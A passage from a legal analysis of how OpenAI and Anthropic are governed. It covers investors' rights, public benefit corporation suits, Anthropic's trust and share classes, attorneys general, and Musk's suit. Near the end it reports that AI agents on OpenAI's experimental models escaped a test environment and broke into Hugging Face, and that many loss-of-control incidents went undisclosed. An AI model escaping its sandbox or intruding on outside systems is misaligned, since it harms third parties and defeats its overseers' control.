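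The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell some of their equity at a valuation of $86 billion, nearly three times April's, and Mathews reported that the deal would probably collapse without Altman. Money may not have been their only motive, since their letter accused the board of undermining the mission, and many may simply have trusted Altman more than the directors. Still, their financial interests were similar to those of the venture firms, which benefited from the revolt without having to organize it. But Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was more dangerous for those firms. If the board had refused to give way, the staff would have moved to Microsoft, and the firms would have owned a share in whatever was left.

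*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic designed their governance to resist profit-seeking shareholders but left themselves open to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and business partners with large stakes in the company's future profits. The argument fits November 2023 well, but it rests heavily on that one crisis, in which the board gave the public hardly any explanation for its actions. A board that had published specific evidence of a safety problem might have kept more of its staff.

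The dismissal also suggests that legal immunity may not be enough to protect a safety decision. OpenAI's directors were about as safe from their investors' lawsuits as any board could be, but they still had to reverse the dismissal within five days.

### How investors became stockholders

After 2023, investors used their contracts to change the structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, in notes that would convert into equity if it became a conventional for-profit company. Fan and Nguyen report that investors could take back their money or renegotiate the valuation unless OpenAI removed both the cap on returns and the nonprofit board's control within two years. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* instead reports that the funding would become debt if OpenAI missed the condition. Either set of terms gave OpenAI a strong reason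 to convert without anyone needing to go to court.

SoftBank, a Japanese investor, similarly made its approval of a much larger investment, $22.5 billion, conditional on OpenAI completing the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

OpenAI completed the recapitalization, which exchanged the old interests for new ones, on 28 October 2025. The operating business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against other interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and gave up its claim to everything above the caps in return for stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% at closing, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it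 to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Investors got only part of what the 2024 notes had called for. The restructuring removed the profit cap, but the Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, stressed that the nonprofit was still in control. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records this among the terms of the restructuring.

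Investors did gain most of the other rights in the table:

- They share in OpenAI's growth without a ceiling.
- Their directors owe a duty of loyalty, which stockholders can enforce with a derivative suit.
- They have the inspection right under section 220.
- The mission no longer comes ahead of their returns in every decision, because directors must now weigh the two.

*What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that directors' duties have changed and that the power to fire directors does not alter the legal duties they owe while in office. The Foundation can remove a director it thinks has neglected the mission, but that director will have had a legal duty to consider investors too.

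These rights probably do not apply to decisions made before the recapitalization. An investor who objected to a decision made in 2024 would have to rely on the agreement in force at the time, which put the mission first. A stockholder who objected to a decision made in 2026 could bring the same kinds of claim as Acme's engineer, and would face the same difficulties.

### Who owns OpenAI now

The 26–27–47 division is already out of date, because OpenAI has since sold more stock:

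- **Microsoft:** In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft put its stake at about 25%. Before the funding rounds that preceded the recapitalization, it had been 32.5%, according to OpenAI (2025).
- **SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia:** In a round of about $110 billion early in 2026, SoftBank and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion each and Amazon up to $50 billion. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated that this would give SoftBank about 13% of the company, Amazon 6% and Nvidia 4%. Amazon was paying only $15 billion up front, with the rest subject to conditions, so its stake could be under 2% for some time.
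- **The Foundation:** At the end of 2025 its equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If new investment has since diluted it as much as Microsoft, it now owns about 24%.

Siegler estimated Microsoft's stake at 23%, lower than the company's own figure. He assumed all the promised money would arrive, which may explain the difference. The private round OpenAI is now trying to complete would dilute existing holders by less than 2%.

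OpenAI's owners may not all have equal claims if the company fails. OpenAI says they all hold the same type of traditional stock, which shares proportionally in any growth. But Microsoft uses a special accounting method for its stake because its "liquidation rights and priorities differ from our underlying ownership interest". Liquidation rights determine who gets paid, and in what order, when a company closes or, often, when someone buys it.

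This dilution does not weaken the Foundation's control, which comes from special voting and governance rights, not the size of its stake. If the Foundation dismissed Altman again, Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia could not vote to overrule it, even with nearly half of the stock between them.

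## Who can enforce a public benefit purpose?

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the public purpose of a Delaware public benefit corporation, and at a private company they must own at least 2% of its shares. OpenAI's business took this form in October 2025, and Anthropic already had it. Both companies also gave the power to choose directors to a body other than ordinary investors, the Foundation at OpenAI and a special trust at Anthropic.

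### What the directors have to balance

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific benefit to people other than its stockholders. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

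The statute doesn't rank these interests. Suppose Acme is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must choose between finishing safety checks and releasing a model early to win $2 billion in new business. They could lawfully do either. Section 365 protects a director who was informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of the decision, a standard close to the business judgment rule. OpenAI's directors have less freedom because the terms of its restructuring let them consider only the mission on safety questions.

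So the form does more to free directors than to bind them. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above what Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, its directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have taken that objection into account, but they could also have sold to him.

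A public benefit purpose gives no rights to the people it is meant to benefit. It does not make directors owe them a duty, so the hospital's patients could not sue Acme's board for neglecting the purpose, even if the charter promised to protect the public from dangerous models.

Stockholders get a report at least every two years. It must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, its standards for measuring progress, the facts on how well the company has done, and an overall assessment. Because the board chooses both the objectives and the standards, it can set easy goals and truthfully report success. A charter or bylaws may require the company to publish the report or have an outside body certify its performance, but the statute requires neither. OpenAI's first report should be due by about October 2027.

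### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Section 367 bars any suit to enforce the balancing duty unless the plaintiffs, alone or together, own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, a stake worth $2 million is enough when that is less than 2%, and for any frontier developer it would be far less.

| Company | Value | 2% of the shares | Stake needed to sue |
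|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, private, at its target valuation | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| OpenAI, if it listed at that value | $1.25 trillion | $25 billion | $2 million |
| Anthropic, at its last private valuation | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic, after its first day of trading | $1.75 trillion | $35 billion | $2 million |

If OpenAI went public at its target valuation, the minimum stake shareholders need to sue its directors would fall by a factor of 12,500, but the directors' duty would stay the same.

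While Acme is private, its engineer and its former tester together own 105,000 shares and would need 20 million to sue. If Acme is listed, the pension fund comes much closer. Its 20,000 shares were worth $2 million at $100 each, which was just enough. But the news that gave the fund a reason to sue also lowered the price to $85, so its shares are now worth $1.7 million and it no longer qualifies. It could look for another stockholder with 3,530 shares to join the suit. It could probably also buy that many shares itself, since the statute counts shares on the day of the suit and the fund already owned some when the release took place.

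Someone could also buy shares in advance to gain the right to sue. A safety charity with $2 million could hold Anthropic shares and challenge decisions the board made after the purchase. It could sell the shares afterwards, though it would risk a fall in their price and have to pay its lawyers. But an investor who thinks Anthropic gives up too much revenue for safety can bring the same kind of suit, because the board must also weigh stockholders' financial interests. I expect more plaintiffs of that kind, since many more people buy shares to make money than to protect a mission.

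At OpenAI, only the Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank and probably Nvidia own more than 2%. The Foundation can replace directors, so it has little need to sue them. The others invested for a return or to secure a customer, and are unlikely to complain that OpenAI is moving too fast. Current and former employees might together own enough to sue, but hundreds of them would have to agree to sue the company whose shares they hope to sell.

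Until 2020, a stockholder could have argued that the threshold did not apply to a direct suit over the balance, because Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits. The legislature then extended the section to "any other type of action". A charter probably can't lower the threshold, because the legislature says elsewhere in the same part of the statute when a charter may change a rule, and it does not say so here. Published accounts of Anthropic's charter do not describe any attempt to change the threshold.

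The minimum stake doesn't apply to other claims. Acme's engineer could still bring an oversight claim with 5,000 shares, because that claim is about the directors' failure to monitor the company, not how they balanced its interests. The directors' lawyers might reply that a complaint about neglected safety at a public benefit corporation is a complaint about balancing, and a court will probably have to decide.

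### What a suit could win

Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, but no court appears to have decided a suit to enforce the balancing duty. The ownership threshold for suing is one likely reason. Few large public benefit corporations have been listed on a stock exchange. Ortutay names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva, all much smaller than Anthropic.

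A plaintiff who won would probably not recover damages. If the directors had no conflict of interest, section 365 does not treat their failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty under an exculpation clause, unless the charter provides otherwise. Such a clause therefore protects them from paying damages. The court could still order the board to act, for example by considering the effects of a release before approving it. Such an order would be most useful before the release, when outside stockholders are least likely to know that anything is wrong.

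The plaintiffs against Acme's directors have better facts than most. The statute protects informed decisions, and Acme's directors received no reports on testing and made no decision about it, so they could hardly claim to have balanced interests they never considered. But a board that spent an hour on the subject and then approved the release would probably win, for much the same reason that Boeing's directors won in 2026.

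### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic decided that the balancing duty was not enough. In its 2023 account of its governance, it pointed out that the public benefit corporation form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no financial interest in the company.

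The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns Anthropic's only share of Class T stock, which cannot earn money but can elect directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Anthropic's board chose the first five, including Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

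The trust was supposed to gain the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's seven directors by 2027. It now nominally has that right, and Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that it can appoint and remove four of the seven. But according to Ortutay, the trust elects three directors by itself, and other stockholders elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent nominating committees, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

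In practice, the trust lacked a board majority shortly before the listing. On 7 October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed three trust appointees, the two Amodeis and one investors' representative on the board. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie, so he could have decided any question that divided the trust's directors from the others.

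The trustees also have a direct say in some releases. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately. But according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger other developers' models already pose. This requirement matters because a developer under competitive pressure is likely to make that argument. However, the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic changes it often.

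Outside that case, Gadinis notes, the trust can't make everyday decisions for the company. The trustees can replace directors whose decisions they dislike, though possibly not a majority of them. Replacing directors is slower than a veto and doesn't help once a model has been released. Anthropic designed the trust this way. It wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and that the trust was for extreme events and long-range questions.

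### Who can enforce the trust

Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue a dishonest or lazy trustee. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people, so someone else must have the right to enforce it, and the public does not have that right.

The trust agreement that Anthropic made public in October makes enforcement hard for outside investors. They need at least 10% of the votes attached to a defined set of shares, which excludes the founders' special share and any stock the trustees own. They must have held that much continuously for a year and keep it until the case ends. If every Anthropic share had a vote, 10% would have been worth about $175 billion after the first day of trading. Some shares have no vote, so the real figure is lower, but probably above $100 billion. People who first bought in the IPO cannot qualify before November 2027, even if they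 pool their shares.

The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can each enforce the agreement without meeting this test. But these are mostly the parties an outsider might want to sue. If the trustees stopped doing their job and the founders were happy about it, probably nobody would have both the right and the motive to go to court.

The trust can't bring a balancing suit either. It owns one share with no market value, so it cannot meet the 2% or $2 million ownership threshold. It has power over board seats, but if it wanted a court to rule on whether Anthropic had neglected its purpose, it would have to find a qualifying stockholder to sue.

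### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Anthropic went public with five classes of common stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and the registration statement describe them:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
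| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects the trust's directors | No |

The Class F share lets the founders elect every director whom the trust does not choose. Issuing new stock cannot dilute it. The founders, who have each pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, keep its votes however many of their other shares they give away. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

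Anthropic warned investors that owners of Class A stock generally cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote. A fund that wanted Anthropic to skip a safety test, or to run more of them, couldn't vote out directors who disagreed. It could still sue, and because Anthropic is now listed, a balancing suit requires holding only $2 million of stock. Litigation may therefore matter more at Anthropic than at a company whose shareholders can replace the board.

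The employee class matters most if someone tries to change the trust. In the 2023 design, changes usually needed the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without it. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the trust to become dominant only after enough of them have left. At that point, according to KSL, the directors would start serving staggered three-year terms so that a new majority of outside shareholders could not replace them all at once.

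The public benefit purpose is less secure than the statute makes it look, because Delaware no longer requires a special supermajority for a company to give up the status. Under the general rules, the board proposes a charter change and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it, unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, the Class F share would supply that majority, though the trust's directors could oppose the change on the board. Stokel-Walker also reports that several parties would have to agree to change the structure.

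### Guardians who do too much or too little

Most critics of these structures worry that profit will override the mission. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think people have paid too little attention to the opposite danger, that directors whom investors cannot remove will take the mission too far. Their paper calls this "Ben & Jerry's risk", according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026).

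When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-controlled territories. In response, seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, and the paper links the dispute to billions of dollars in lost market value at Unilever. The board did not get its way, because Unilever transferred the rights so that sales could continue. Fried told Fortune (2026) that it was "an ill-considered arrangement" and that he had assumed nobody would copy it.

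Fried and Reiter see the same two failures in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. The board endangered its investors' money, and most of the directors who had acted later left, as did several prominent safety researchers. The first failure is hard to dispute, but the second depends on why the board acted. Stokel-Walker notes that the independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. If that is right, we can learn little from the episode about guardians who sacrifice too much for safety, because the board was not acting for safety. It still supports the narrower point that guardians who lose a fight may leave the mission with fewer defenders.

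The paper rates Anthropic's arrangement better in one respect, because a supermajority of investors can remove the trustees who guard the company's mission. It describes this power as a "kill switch" that limits how much harm the trustees can do, but acknowledges that it may also make them less effective on safety.

Skeptics made that objection first. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The agreement was secret then, and now that it is public, the objection needs revising. Outside investors hold too few votes to overrule the trust by themselves. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees now have that power, so the trust is poorly protected against the people who run Anthropic.

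Anthropic's share structure addresses only part of the Harvard Law Review's warning about employees and business partners with large stakes. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has no ordinary votes, but employees have a class of their own. Many of them joined because of the mission and might defend the trust, as some of OpenAI's staff probably thought they were defending their company's mission in 2023. But they also own stock whose price could fall if the trustees held back a model.

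*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says the company saw the trust as a "modest experiment". It defends the stockholders' override as a safeguard, with a required supermajority that rises as the technology grows more powerful. Anthropic explained that it is rare to get a structure like this right on the first try. That is a good reason to have an override, but a weaker reason to give the founders much of the power to use it, since they are the executives the trust may one day need to restrain.

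Much therefore depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In October there were four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Unlike Christiano, none of them made his name in AI safety. They may well be better than a specialist at standing up to a chief executive, but they would first have to notice that a safety test had gone wrong, and they would rely largely on Anthropic for that information.

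## What can attorneys general and donors do when a charity is in control?

A state attorney general can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose, even without owning shares in anything the charity controls. Among the leading developers, this matters only for OpenAI, because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, chooses the directors of its business.

### Who can sue on a charity's behalf

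A charity has no shareholders, and the people it serves are usually too large or vague a group to defend their own interests in court. Delaware and California therefore give the job to the attorney general, the state's elected chief lawyer. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, so its attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees the OpenAI Foundation too.

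California lets a few other people sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court allowed a minority of a medical college's trustees to challenge the majority's plan to stop teaching osteopathy, partly because the attorney general cannot watch every charity. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), it held that a director who has sued can continue the case even if her colleagues then remove her from the board. The attorney general can also authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue at the relator's own expense, but the attorney general keeps control of the case.

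It is unclear whether these rules would help a director of the OpenAI Foundation, which is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that a director who owns no stock cannot bring a derivative suit. The Foundation's directors elect their own successors, so they may count as its members and be able to sue despite that ruling, but this is untested.

Donors usually lose any say over their money once they have given it, unless the gift came with enforceable conditions. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue over $1 million it had given for a professorship at UCLA, because the gift agreement required the money to go elsewhere if UCLA broke its terms.

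Suppose a charity whose purpose is to develop AI safely controls Acme. After the half-tested release, Acme's engineer can bring her oversight claim against Acme's directors because she owns shares. Neither a retired teacher who gave the charity $5,000 nor the hospital's patients can sue the charity's directors for letting the release happen, but the attorney general can. She doesn't have to ask the board first or show that Acme lost money, and she can demand documents before suing, while the engineer can get only the documents section 220 allows. In California, the attorney general has ten years to bring a charity case.

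The engineer's one advantage is that she needs nobody's permission. The teacher and the patients cannot make the attorney general act if she is busy or uninterested.

An attorney general may also act for reasons that have little to do with the charity. In 2002 the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company, and pays for a school for poor children, planned to sell the company, whose shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, won a court order stopping the sale because of the harm to the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, an effect that few shareholder suits come close to having on a company.

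### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business and made the nonprofit a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan got out, and she hired an investment bank, Moelis, to help analyze the deal. Bonta said in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his own investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it must have begun in the spring of 2024.

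Members of the public could only send petitions. The consumer group Public Citizen had been urging Bonta to investigate since early 2024, and its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* cited Elon Musk's lawsuit in support. More than 50 organizations asked him to halt the conversion until OpenAI's charitable assets, which they valued at up to $300 billion, were back in nonprofit hands, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) replied that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". In a footnote, it set aside for the time being arguments about the extent of Bonta's authority and whether California or Delaware law applied.

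By then OpenAI had changed its plan and agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, although OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit. On 28 October 2025 both offices announced they would not object to the new plan.

In return they secured some 20 commitments. The main ones appear below, with the likely ways of enforcing them.

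| Commitment | Who could probably enforce it | What a court might order |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them | The Foundation; an attorney general, if the Foundation gave up the power improperly | A ruling on who the lawful directors are |
| On safety and security, those directors consider only the mission | The Foundation, by replacing them; possibly a stockholder; an attorney general only indirectly | That the directors reconsider a decision |
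| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under a contract with OpenAI Group | That OpenAI Group stop the release |
| Senior executives are available to meet the attorneys general every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year | Either attorney general | Attendance and timely information |
| The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes in control or purpose (21 days in California) | Either attorney general | A delay until the office has had its notice |
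| OpenAI Group publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | Either attorney general | Publication |
| Within a year, two Foundation directors stay off OpenAI Group's board | Either attorney general | A change to the boards |

The memorandum California Attorney General Bonta signed sets no fines. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Both sides accepted its jurisdiction, so OpenAI can't easily question Bonta's authority again in a dispute over these terms. The agreement has no expiry date, and neither side can end it alone. Its only parties are the attorney general and the Foundation, so if OpenAI Group broke a commitment, Bonta would probably have to sue the Foundation to make it use its control over the business.

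### How strong the commitments are

The mission-only rule is the most important commitment and one of the hardest for an attorney general to enforce. OpenAI promised in the memorandum that OpenAI Group's charter would contain the rule. If the directors ignored the rule, Bonta would have trouble showing that the Foundation had broken the memorandum, because the rule would still be in the charter.

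Bonta would have to argue instead that the Foundation's directors had neglected their own duty to the mission by leaving such people in office. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, argues that the attorneys general could do this, and could also step in if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), though, the Delaware Supreme Court judged a charitable foundation's directors by much the same standards as the directors of a business. A committee that heard about a risk, discussed it and approved the release would probably win, as Boeing's directors did in the 2026 suit over the door plug. Bonta would have a better case if the committee, like Acme's board, had never asked about testing.

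The committee can, but doesn't have to, require safety measures or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. When Not For Private Gain wrote, OpenAI had not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's full authority. The group also doubted that a few part-time directors without their own staff could supervise thousands of employees.

Other stockholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's charter lets them remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote of the shares. If the Foundation now owns about 24%, removing a director without its support would take nearly nine-tenths of the other shares. Investors could use this power to remove a director they thought too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

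Most of the Foundation's rights last only while it holds a special class of stock, and its own board decides whether to give up that stock. The attorney general would get 21 days' notice of a change of control and could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study it. But to stop the change, he would have to persuade a court that the directors were betraying the charity's purpose.

Not For Private Gain called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission" but much better than the first plan. It criticized the mission-only rule because the rule does not clearly cover subjects such as lobbying. It also raised the concern that the Foundation's warrant for extra shares gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed, because the warrant depends on how fast OpenAI's share price rises. The first term of the California memorandum keeps the headquarters of both the Foundation and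 the business in California, and the preamble praises OpenAI for creating jobs and tax revenue. Those things matter to voters but have little to do with whether OpenAI's models are safe.

Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, was harsher. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023 complicates this claim, since the nonprofit's board did use its control, though apparently not over safety. But the board could not make the dismissal last, which supports Weissman's broader point.

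Both attorneys general answered such doubts by promising to keep watching. Bonta said he would keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. Jennings pointed to her office's record and said "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

### What has happened since

OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to have a second Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and it met that deadline about seven weeks early. The first was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. In July 2026 the company added two bank chief executives, Nubank's David Vélez and BNY's Robin Vince (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*), but they joined both boards. Paul Christiano became the second separate director on 9 September, when he joined only the Foundation's board.

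California's memorandum calls for "at least one current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025. Delaware's version asks only for two Foundation directors who are not on OpenAI Group's board. Neither office appears to have objected to Christiano's appointment, which probably served the purpose better than taking an existing director off OpenAI Group's board would have. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the deal, accepts that OpenAI met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, since the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

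The nine directors who sit on both boards must pursue the mission on the nonprofit's board and weigh it against investors' returns on OpenAI Group's board, except on safety. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their duties, which OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer helps to provide.

Christiano also joined the safety committee, which makes the final decision on releases (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). On joining, he wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having said this publicly as a director, he will find it hard to claim later that he was unaware of the risk.

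California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

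The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group, but its legal grounds are unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which depends on a charity controlling OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta probably chose these grounds because they do not require him to prove that any director acted in bad faith. He can also ask for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, although the court could find many more violations if it counted each person OpenAI had misled. The court order Bonta wants, which would require OpenAI to change how it tests models, would matter much more than the penalties.

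OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit raises doubts about how well the regular meetings work. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office timely information about its operations, yet he had to issue subpoenas, and he alleges that they produced little more than "a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is right, the attorney general of OpenAI's home state had a signed agreement and subpoena power but got only a rough count of the incidents, without detailed information about all of them. A stockholder using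 section 220 would probably get less.

Jennings does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI since October 2025.

### Musk's suit as a donor

Elon Musk tried to get a court to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a broader one in federal court in August.

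His complaint eventually contained more than two dozen claims, including fraud and antitrust violations. Three were left for the trial:

- OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had broken a charitable trust that Musk's donations created.
- They had unjustly enriched themselves at the charity's expense.
- Microsoft had helped them to break the trust.

Musk could not sue as an ordinary donor, so he argued that he had given the money on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public. OpenAI denied making this promise. It pointed out that Musk had discussed a for-profit company in 2017 and wanted to control it. It also accused him of suing to hold OpenAI back as a competitor of xAI.

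Musk got no help from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whom he had named as a defendant. In early 2025 Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, citing the Constitution's limits on suing states in federal court (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). His office later declined to join Musk's side and wrote that it did not see how the suit served the public interest. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring while the case went on. In January 2026 she ruled that Musk had enough evidence for the case to go to a jury.

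The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all testified. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, valued the suit at $150 billion. Musk wanted the money to go to the charity, much as a derivative suit returns money to the company, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. A judge decides whether to grant remedies like these, so the jury's verdict was only advisory.

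The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring the main claim, so it was late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. OpenAI had created its capped-profit company in 2019 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft that year. In September 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk said he still trusted Altman's assurances then, and realized what had happened only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing a much larger investment.

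On 18 May the jury found unanimously, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's donations had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the western states, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If he won the appeal, he would still have to prove his case.

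The time limit that defeated Musk would not necessarily stop Bonta. A ten-year limit counted from the creation of the capped-profit company runs until March 2029, and later decisions have later deadlines. Bonta agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, but the memorandum makes this conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. He would be more likely to use an old claim as leverage in a new dispute than to try to undo a restructuring he negotiated.

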